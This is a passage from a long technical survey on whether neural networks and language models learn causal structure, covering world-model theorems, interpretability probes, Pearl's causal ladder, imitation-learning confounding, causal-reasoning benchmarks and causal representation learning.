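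This objection matters to anyone who hopes to find a causal graph inside a network. It matters less to premise 4, which is about causal information, not how a network stores it. If "interventions" means all mixtures of local interventions, the theorem proves premise 4 for almost all environments. For a network that has to cope with just one new hospital, the premise remains unproved, and the hypertension example shows that it can be false.

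### A result that cuts both ways

The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it can count against premise 5 as well as for premise 4. If a network trained only to predict proved robust enough, it would have causal information, and the claim that such networks acquire only associations would be false. Researchers can test this by observing the network's behaviour, without settling what its training objective can teach.

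No training method can produce this kind of robustness if its data and built-in assumptions leave the causal model undetermined. Richens and Everitt give the example of predicting a label from a feature that the label causes, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. If someone adds similar shadows to the images at random, the best predictor stops using the shadow. If the feature instead caused the label, as smoking causes lung disease, the best predictor would still use the feature after someone changed it at random. To handle both cases, a network must represent which of the two causes the other, and the data often don't determine this, as with the two coins.

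Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help because they show how the feature is distributed there. If an intervention on the label changes that distribution, the label must affect the feature. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer to new environments can involve a hidden causal discovery problem.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. A network may have the causal information and still decide badly by misusing it, so one wrong answer after a shift doesn't prove that the network lacks a causal model.

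### Agents that pursue goals

A second theorem concerns agents that face new goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states. Each action moves the environment to a new state with a certain probability. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth.

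The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 80% of the time. The agent's goal is either to press the left button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pulls, or to press the right button and then have it open on more than k. Its first press commits it to one of these options. The right button is the better choice when k is small, and the left button is better from k = 80 upwards. An observer who sees the agent switch at 80 can infer that the lever works about 80% of the time, without ever pulling it.

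Richens and colleagues allow the agent some failures. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.8, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.057. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could gives at most 0.08, and if it keeps that up to depth 1,001, the limit falls to 0.025. Long sequences of sub-goals therefore require accurate knowledge even from a fairly unreliable agent.

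An agent that optimises only for the next step doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave optimally even when its behaviour puts no limits on what those probabilities could be.

They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The reconstruction still had a low average error, which shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

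The theorem shows only a limited amount about causes. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the transition probabilities describe the effects of the agent's own actions, which belong on the second rung of Pearl's ladder. But they don't reveal how the parts of a state affect one another. Suppose pressing a button may light a lamp and ring a bell at the same moment, and the two usually happen together. The lamp's circuit might trigger the bell, or the bell's circuit might trigger the lamp. An agent that knows how often each combination follows a press can plan for any goal involving lamps and bells without knowing which circuit triggers the other. But it would need to know this if someone disconnected the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

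The original theorem covers only agents that observe the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both conditions and reduced the range of goals that the agent must handle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average, rather than on every goal. When the agent can't see the whole state, Nayebi's theorems no longer recover the underlying transition probabilities, but they show that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require different predictions. Nayebi also proved that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not generally determine counterfactuals.

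Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption of uniform competence. They consider agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any level of failure short of total failure, there is some goal on which it does worse. This counts against the idea that one could learn an imperfect agent's environment to any accuracy by giving it ever deeper goals. It does not refute the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

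Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent on the web might know exactly what happens when it submits a checkout form but have a wrong model of pages it never needs. Their limit on the error is also tighter than the earlier formula's, at 0.014 compared with 0.058 for depth 101, δ = 0.05 and a true probability of 0.8. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but not discover unknown facts about the world.

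### The board inside an Othello network

These theorems rely on behaviour alone. Other researchers have looked for world models inside networks, and the best-known early example uses the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. As Richens and Everitt recount, the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that the network represented the board in a simple linear form.

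This is good evidence that predicting sequences can lead a network to represent the process behind them, but it is weaker evidence against the causal argument. The moves completely determine the board, so the network could learn the rule without having to deal with confounding, as with SCAN's commands.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and examined the labels the networks predicted for other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that uses the board should predict the same label for all of them. Across many such tests, it should also usually predict different labels for different positions.

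A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1 for treating identical positions alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different positions apart, while the untrained one scored 0.84. After training on games, the other four kinds of network got better at the first task but worse at the second.

The reason seems to be that the networks grouped together positions with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. This fits the earlier studies. The network has information about the board and uses it to find legal moves, but it doesn't use the whole board as a basis for new tasks, which its original training didn't require.

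### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in solar systems it had not seen.

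The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance. The search was capable of finding Newton's law, and did so when the researchers replaced the transformer with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

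*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to this study, traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting vector. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute distances. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.

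These changes were not enough to produce Newton's force. The deciding factor was how many past positions the network could see. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that a linear formula could recover from the network's internal activity:

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Under Newton's laws, two successive positions close together in time are enough to work out the next one. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something like the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

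The reply shows that the original failure was not a fixed limit of transformers, but it answers only part of the criticism. The sun in these simulations always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which is easier to learn than the full law. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would apply the law to new tasks. Finally, someone who already knew Newton's physics had to choose the number two.

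The orbit results don't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the networks made their good predictions on undisturbed orbits, where the ellipse and the force law agree. If a collision knocked a planet off course, the two would give different predictions. A network that used the force law would need only two positions after the collision to predict the new orbit, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep mixing the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that used the force law could cope with situations very unlike its training. On the ordinary orbits they tested, the networks that saw more positions predicted more accurately, so an engineer who chose by prediction error would have picked a network that fitted ellipses.

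## What networks can learn about causes from text and from acting

The networks that predicted orbits were trained only on planetary positions. A language model is also trained on physics textbooks, which state Newton's law and describe what happens when something knocks a planet off course. This difference matters for premise 5, the claim that networks trained to predict acquire only associations, and it led Pearl to revise his view.

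### Pearl's revision

In a January review of the past year in *Causal Inference (CI)*, Pearl (2023) wrote that he had answered "in the negative" the question of whether data-fitting methods could ever acquire causal abilities. By September he had tried ChatGPT, and he told Mackenzie that he had had to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He said the restrictions of the ladder no longer held because the data were text, which may contain information from the two upper rungs. For example, a medical article may report a randomised trial.

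Pearl tested ChatGPT with a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would he have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? With a structural causal model, one can answer in three steps:

1. The prisoner died, so the captain must have given the signal.
2. Replace the first rifleman's equation with "does not fire" and keep the other equations.
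3. The second rifleman still sees the signal and fires, so the prisoner still dies.

Someone reasoning from records of past executions would conclude the opposite, because the two riflemen always act together. Whenever the first did not fire, neither did the second, and the prisoner lived.

ChatGPT at first digressed into topics such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier would have fired and the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl graded this answer A+, but he still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said the user would have to start prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

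This is weak evidence either way. The puzzle and its solution had been in print for five years, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but Pearl gave no example of ChatGPT failing on the inoculation problem.

His position has changed little since. In January 2026, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* of Sam Harris's podcast, he discussed why language models won't lead to human-level general intelligence (Harris, 2026). He gave his reasons at more length to The Peterman Post. Language models, he said, summarise what physicians and reviewers have already concluded about patients, and don't look at the patients directly. This gives them information from the higher rungs without violating the ladder, but the information carries the biases of the people who wrote it down.

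Pearl also proposed a test in which the system gets raw data on patients, cancer and smoking and can run some experiments, but can't see the articles on the internet. He thinks today's language models would fail. He accepts that a machine that could fake correct answers to causal questions would deserve credit for the real ability, because the number of possible questions grows too fast for any memory to hold the answers. But he thinks language models avoid this difficulty by taking the answers from people.

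Premise 5 has to change, but the causal hierarchy theorem still stands because it never covered data that report interventions. The premise can still hold for a network trained on hospital records or photographs. For a network trained on text, the question is whether it can do more with causal statements than repeat them.

### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can't reason causally, even when they state causal facts correctly. For example, a researcher could measure altitude and temperature in many places and try to infer which affects the other. A language model can learn the answer from a sentence in an encyclopedia, without any measurements.

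One real example is the correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats per person and how many Nobel laureates it has. National wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, each country flips three fair coins, one for wealth, one for chocolate and one for prizes. It eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and wins many prizes if the wealth and prize coins both land heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. If someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter of them would still win many prizes.

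The figures for chocolate and prizes alone can't establish this. But suppose most articles on the subject explain that wealth causes both. The causal graph is then part of the observed data, and a model that predicts the articles well will reproduce it. Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such articles a meta structural causal model. Its associations between statements contain answers about interventions in another model, here the one relating wealth, chocolate and prizes.

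Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating that fact minimised the training error. If so, language models are "causal parrots". The researchers acknowledge that most of this is nearly impossible to verify, because that would require identifying the processes that generated the causal statements in the training text.

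In one test, Zečević and colleagues asked language models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and two other models got 50% and 20%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all of them right. The researchers suspect that it had been trained on their questions, which they had already published, but they call this speculation.

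Another of their results fits the parrot account less well. Some questions used invented words, such as "quab" and "blaong", in place of real causes and effects. GPT-4 got all six of these questions right, and GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 couldn't have memorized facts about invented words, so it must have used the statements in the question. It may have learned only a verbal pattern for chains of causes, but a pattern that works for any words is more general than a stored fact.

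Emre Kıcıman and colleagues made part of the opposing case in 2023, reporting that language models did well on causal questions. One test was a collection of 108 pairs of variables, where the task was to identify the cause in each pair. Zečević and colleagues reply that the models saw only the variables' names, so high accuracy shows at most that the models had learned relevant facts. They add that the collection's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct.

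This objection to calling the result causal discovery is fair, but knowledge of this kind is still useful. The two coins that usually agree could come from any of three causal models, and no amount of data would show which one. If the variables were called "rain" and "wet street", a language model could supply the direction of the arrow. That direction would be an assumption from outside the data, which the hierarchy theorem requires.

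### Learning to experiment from records

A network can also learn from records how to discover new causal facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) compare this to becoming a scientist by reading about other people's experiments.

Lampinen and colleagues' simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal graph in each episode. An expert sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses the results to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions from records of many episodes, without letting it act during training.

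Variable D never affected variable E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E always ran through D. The network, now choosing its own actions, carried out the experiments, used the link from D to E that was absent from training, and earned close to the highest possible reward.

In an invented example, raising A, B, C or D by one unit changes E by 0.3, 0, −0.5 or 2, respectively. The right choice is to raise D, although raising D never changed E in any training episode. Each variable had its own input and its own action, so the network had no built-in tendency to treat D like the others. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network with four simpler rules, two based on correlations and two on the most striking result of the experiments. The network's choices matched the expert's more closely than any of these rules did.

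Copying the expert works here because both parts of the task are easy to copy. The experiments follow a fixed routine that suits any of the graphs, and the later choice depends only on their results, all of which the network is given. The expert uses no information that the network lacks, so no confounder links the expert's actions to their outcomes. The network still had to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

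Explanations in words helped with harder tasks. In one task, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the player is rewarded for picking the object that is unique in whichever property matters in that episode. The player can first alter objects to find out which property matters. Lampinen and colleagues gave this task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the properties ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

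Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the rewarded object was always unique in all three properties. The networks could not tell from the rewards which property mattered, just as red cubes and blue spheres can't separate colour from shape. Some networks also had to predict explanations about either shape or texture, which supplied the missing assumption. When different objects were later unique in different properties, these networks chose by the property their explanations had described. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that language may provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl found lacking in 2018.

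These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the records contained interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. But their work refutes the broader claim that passive training confines a network to the lowest level of the hierarchy. It is less clear how far their findings extend, since their causal graphs were small and had no loops.

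### When a learner mistakes its own action for evidence

Copying an expert is more dangerous when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens that box, and a learner trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

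In the records, every opened box contains the prize, so P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. This is a correct prediction about the expert. Now the learner has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by opening each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats its own choice like an expert's choice, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1. The right calculation is

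P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The prize's location is a confounder because it determines both the expert's choice and the outcome. When the learner chooses, the location no longer affects the choice, so the choice is not evidence about the location. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

Over many rounds the mistake can get worse. In their second example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner happens to pull arm 3 and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, which counts against it. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so a learner that treats its own pull as evidence doubles the odds in favour of arm 3 after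 every failure:

| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Belief that arm 3 is best, if own pulls count as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each method. Learners that counted their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. One pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. Learners that treated their pulls as interventions explored more, and all three ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

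A language model can also mistake its own words for evidence. A doctor who names a diagnosis in a report has usually seen the test results, so in training text, a stated diagnosis is evidence that supporting results exist. If the model guesses a diagnosis, it may continue as though test results supported it. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the conversation contains plenty of information about the hidden facts, and large when it doesn't.

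The paper also describes a remedy in which the learner chooses an action and the expert then reveals what he would have done at that point. Training penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the episode continues from the learner's own action. The learner therefore trains on histories in which its own choices carry no hidden information.

This requires an expert the learner can consult. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved when the learner has only recordings. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. Even a collection of every possible sequence of events would have this problem, so a solution needs assumptions about the hidden facts.

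### The brake light

A learner can also fail because its input includes too much information. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a network that learns to drive by copying a person. One version's input includes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so in the recordings a lit indicator reliably predicts that the driver will be braking at the next moment, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. A version without the dashboard in its input has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

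De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by showing the learner its previous action. In the game Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not seen, but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving study in which networks that received the car's past path predicted the human driver better than networks that did not. Their cars covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other cars, and needed human help more than twice as often.

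Held-out recordings can't reveal this failure, because the expert produced them too. The distribution shift occurs only when the learner starts to act, because its own actions cause it.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can follow many policies, each relying on a different set of inputs. With just the brake light and the pedestrian as inputs, there are four policies. One uses neither input, two use one input each, and one uses both. The system then looks for the best policy, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree or by trying policies in the environment and comparing their rewards. A few drives would be enough to rule out waiting for the brake light.

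### What trial and error repairs

Reinforcement learning removes the source of both mistakes because the learner's own choices produce the data, so the expert's hidden reasons no longer connect action and outcome. A learner that opens boxes without knowing where the prize is will find it half the time, and training will correct its predicted probability of finding the prize from 1 to ½. A learner that waits for the brake light will crash and lose its reward.

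Most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text, so premise 5 describes only part of their training.

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he said it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, and can't work out the effect of two actions together from having done each separately.

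He overstated the first of these limits. A network can guess the value of an untried move from similar positions, and chess programs constantly face positions they have never met, but nothing guarantees that the guess is right. The second limit is the problem of the two treatments that nobody has received together. More trials of each treatment alone would not solve it, no matter who runs them.

A system that learns by trial and error also learns only about the environments in which it acts. If a self-driving car trains only in dry weather, its rewards contain no information about braking on ice. Lampinen and colleagues' network coped with new causal graphs because its training covered many graphs and it could experiment before it had to perform. A system that must get its first attempt right, such as a car on an icy road, can't experiment first.

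### Tests of causal reasoning in words

Several benchmarks test language models on explicit causal questions. The best known is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each example has a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a question from one of Pearl's three rungs, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that turns the problem into English. For the drug example, a CLadder question could be whether taking the drug would increase the chance of survival, given the graph and some probabilities.

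Early models did little better than guessing on CLadder, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined whether this progress is real. They found that many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the question and checking whether it asks about an increase or a decrease. This shortcut would fail in the drug example, where treated patients survived more often although the drug lowers survival on average. It works almost perfectly on CLadder, so such reversals must be rare there.

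Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. They also tested four language models that had probably never seen CLadder. These scored between 52% and 64% at first, but all four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

To see what information frontier models were using, the researchers removed parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But small changes in wording could affect accuracy much more. On one question that GPT-5.2 always got right, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost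 always wrong.

On CounterBench, a benchmark of counterfactual questions similar to CLadder, all the frontier models tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data.

There are strong reasons not to take CLadder scores at face value, but the evidence for what the models do instead is weaker. Developers keep their training data secret, so nobody can confirm that the models saw CLadder. A good reasoner without the graph might also assume the most ordinary one and often be right. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench must have usable patterns of its own, and it is unclear why much more capable models scored no better than chance there.

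Other tests show partial success. *METER* (2026) uses questions about a given text and includes a comparison with people:

| | Discovering causes | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 81.9% | 73.1% |

The model's deficit grows from 11 points on intervention to 18 on counterfactuals. This matches the order of Pearl's ladder, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information from the upper rungs. People's scores fall in the same order, and questions with more steps would produce a similar decline. Larger models also did steadily better on both kinds of question, and models trained to reason lost less accuracy on the higher rungs, so the deficit doesn't look fixed.

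Questions without a single short answer are even harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on tracing the consequences of an imagined change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A total score doesn't show why a model failed, so *CausalT5k* (2026) labels 18 types of case. It checks for "rung collapse", in which a model answers a question about an intervention or a counterfactual with only an association, for example by saying that a drug saves lives because more treated patients survive. It also tests whether models give in when a user pushes a wrong answer, and whether they decline to answer when they have too little information. The last test is especially relevant to the hierarchy theorem, because the right response to many causal questions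 about observed data is that the data aren't enough to answer them.

### A proof nobody had written

In mathematics, language models now appear to do more than summarise what people have written. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude had learned from human mathematics, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But no human text contained the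 proof, so it could not have come from summarising existing texts.

The proof is relevant to one part of causal reasoning, which is deducing the effect of an intervention from a stated causal graph and the relevant probabilities. Pearl's do-calculus gives rules for this. The firing-squad puzzle also requires only deduction, once it is clear that each rifleman fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to make such deductions, even if today's models often make mistakes when they answer causal questions in ordinary language.

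Pearl's proposed test requires a system to work like a scientist with raw data, who has to find out which assumptions are true when several may fit the data equally well. This differs from mathematics, where the axioms are given and whatever follows from them is settled. In the drug example, even a system that was very good at proofs could not tell from the treatment and survival columns alone that the survivors lived because of a hidden resistance. It would have to learn this from somebody who knew, or give the drug to patients at random and see who lived.

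## Building causal structure into neural networks

People who know how a system works can build that knowledge into a network's design, leaving training to determine only what can be learned from the data. Proposals for doing this differ in how much prior knowledge they require. Some need a complete causal graph, while others need only the assumption that the same mechanisms recur in new environments.

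### One network for each mechanism

A neural causal model requires a causal graph. Xia and colleagues represent each variable's mechanism with a small network that takes the variable's direct causes in the graph and random noise as inputs. If the graph allows for a hidden confounder between two variables, their networks share a source of noise. To intervene on a variable, the user replaces its network with a constant and runs the others as before.

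Wiring the networks this way excludes every model that contradicts the graph. Xia and colleagues prove that it doesn't exclude too much, because some setting of the weights still gives the right answer for every intervention. But several settings may fit the data and disagree about an effect, so the user needs to know when this has happened. Their procedure trains two copies of the model:

1. Both copies learn to reproduce the observed data.
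2. One copy also tries to make the effect in question as large as possible, and the other tries to make it as small as possible.
3. The weight on this extra aim falls during training, so that fitting the data comes to matter most.
4. If the copies end with the same answer, the data and the graph determine the effect. If they stay apart, the effect is not identifiable.

The copy that pushes the effect up minimises

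the average of −log P(record) − λ log P(y | do(x)),

where λ fell from 1 to 0.001 in the experiments. The other copy has log(1 − P(y | do(x))) in the last term.

The two coins agree in 90% of cases. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, both copies of the network should give a probability of 0.9 that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, one copy can go as low as 0.45 and the other as high as 0.95. The networks that gave 21.1% and 64.8% in the invented study of diet and blood pressure were a pair of this kind.

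With perfect training and unlimited data, the procedure correctly classifies every effect in every graph as identifiable or not, as the do-calculus does. Xia and colleagues tested it on eight small simulated systems. In the four where the effect was identifiable, the gap between the copies slowly shrank towards zero, and the model estimated the effect about as well as a specialised statistical method. In the other four, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. A network that did not use the graph and estimated the effect as P(y | x) was right only in the one system where the two are equal.

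The procedure can't detect a mistake in the graph. If the coins had a hidden common cause that the graph left out, both copies would give 0.9 when the correct answer was 0.5.

### Finding the variables in raw data

A causal graph connects variables such as diet and blood pressure, but a camera records only pixels. Causal representation learning aims to recover the variables and causal relations that generated the raw data. The main obstacle is that different sets of variables can explain the same images equally well.

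Suppose that each photograph in a collection depends on the brightness of a lamp, L, and the angle of the camera, C. The two vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network could describe each photograph by L and C. It could also use

A = (L + C)/√2 and B = (L − C)/√2.

A and B are also independent bell curves with variance 1, and anyone who has them can work out L and C. A network that draws photographs from A and B can therefore produce exactly the same collection, and no number of further photographs would show which description is the causal one. Other kinds of data can:

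| Data | Description by L and C | Description by A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | Independent | Independent |
| Someone raises the lamp by 2 | L rises by 2 | A and B both rise by 1.4 |
| An environment where L has variance 4 | Independent | Correlation of 0.6 |
| Two photographs with the same lamp setting but different angles | Only C differs | A and B both differ |

Each extra kind of data helps only if we make an assumption. The intervention on the lamp favours L and C if we assume that an intervention changes one variable at a time. If a photographer always raised the lamp and the camera angle by the same amount, only A would change, and we would wrongly prefer A and B to L and C. The second environment helps because the variance of L changed and that of C did not. If both variances had risen to 4, A and B would still have been independent.

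Theorems in this field state which assumptions are enough. For their result on learning from images and captions, Kong and colleagues arrange concepts in levels. The caption determines the highest-level concepts, such as "peacock", these determine lower-level ones, such as "beak" and "tail", and the lowest level determines the image. Write u for all the concepts on one level and v for those on the next level down. The theorem says that a model which fits the data perfectly recovers each concept separately:

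v̂ᵢ = hᵢ(vⱼ),

where v̂ᵢ is a learned concept, vⱼ is the one true concept that matches it, and hᵢ is an invertible function. The model might number the concepts differently or measure a beak on another scale, but it would not mix the beak with the tail. It can then also recover which concepts affect which. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The image preserves all the information in the concepts. On every level, a smooth invertible function turns the concepts and the remaining noise into the image.
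- The probability density p(v | u) is smooth.
- Concepts on the same level are independent given the level above, so p(v | u) is the product of the separate p(vᵢ | u).
- The concepts respond to the level above in sufficiently different ways. If v contains n concepts, there must be 2n + 1 settings of u across which the slopes and curvatures of log p(v | u) change in 2n linearly independent ways.

For ten features of a face, the last assumption requires 21 different settings of the concepts above them. Under the third assumption, features on the same level cannot directly affect each other, which Kong and colleagues list as a limitation. Assumptions about unobserved variables are also hard to check.

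### A test with real light

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on a physical device whose true variables they controlled. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the filters' angles, θ₁ and θ₂. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). The methods had to recover these five settings from images and sensor readings, without being told what they were.

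An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels could predict all five from new images, so the images contained the information.

One of the three methods, by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, uses interventions. It assumes that the hidden variables follow linear equations with normally distributed noise, that a fixed, noiseless function turns them into images, and that each variable is intervened on in at least one environment. Gamella and colleagues chose the tunnel's settings to satisfy the assumptions about the variables and interventions, and collected 60,000 images. They also ran the method on images from a noiseless simulator with the same settings.

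| Images | Match with the true settings (1 is perfect) | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The method also produced very different graphs in its five runs on the real images. The main difference between the two sets of images was noise. The real light flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds errors. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect which hidden variable an intervention has changed.

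A second method compares different views of the same situation, here the images and readings from various sensors, to find the variables they share. It recovered shared variables better than unshared ones but could not separate the two filter angles, even though one view came from a sensor that measured one of the angles almost perfectly. The third method learns from sequences over time. None of the three recovered the settings consistently, and most also failed on the simulated images.

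This is strong evidence that the methods were not ready for practical use in 2025, because most real scenes are much more complicated than a light tunnel. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the researchers favoured methods with public code. They also set the causal relations among the five settings themselves, so the experiment could not test whether real causes follow the equations these methods assume.

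### Whether causal models adapt faster

If a network has a separate module for each mechanism, a shift that changes one mechanism should require retraining only one module. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that the model with the correct causal structure therefore adapts fastest to a new environment. If so, a learner could tell which of two variables causes the other by training a model for each direction and seeing which one adapts faster.

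Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that this depends on where the intervention occurs. Their argument can be followed with the two coins, assuming that X causes Y. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), while the reverse model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both fit the original data perfectly, but they have to change different numbers after an intervention:

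| Intervention | Changes in the causal model | Changes in the reverse model |
|---|---|---|
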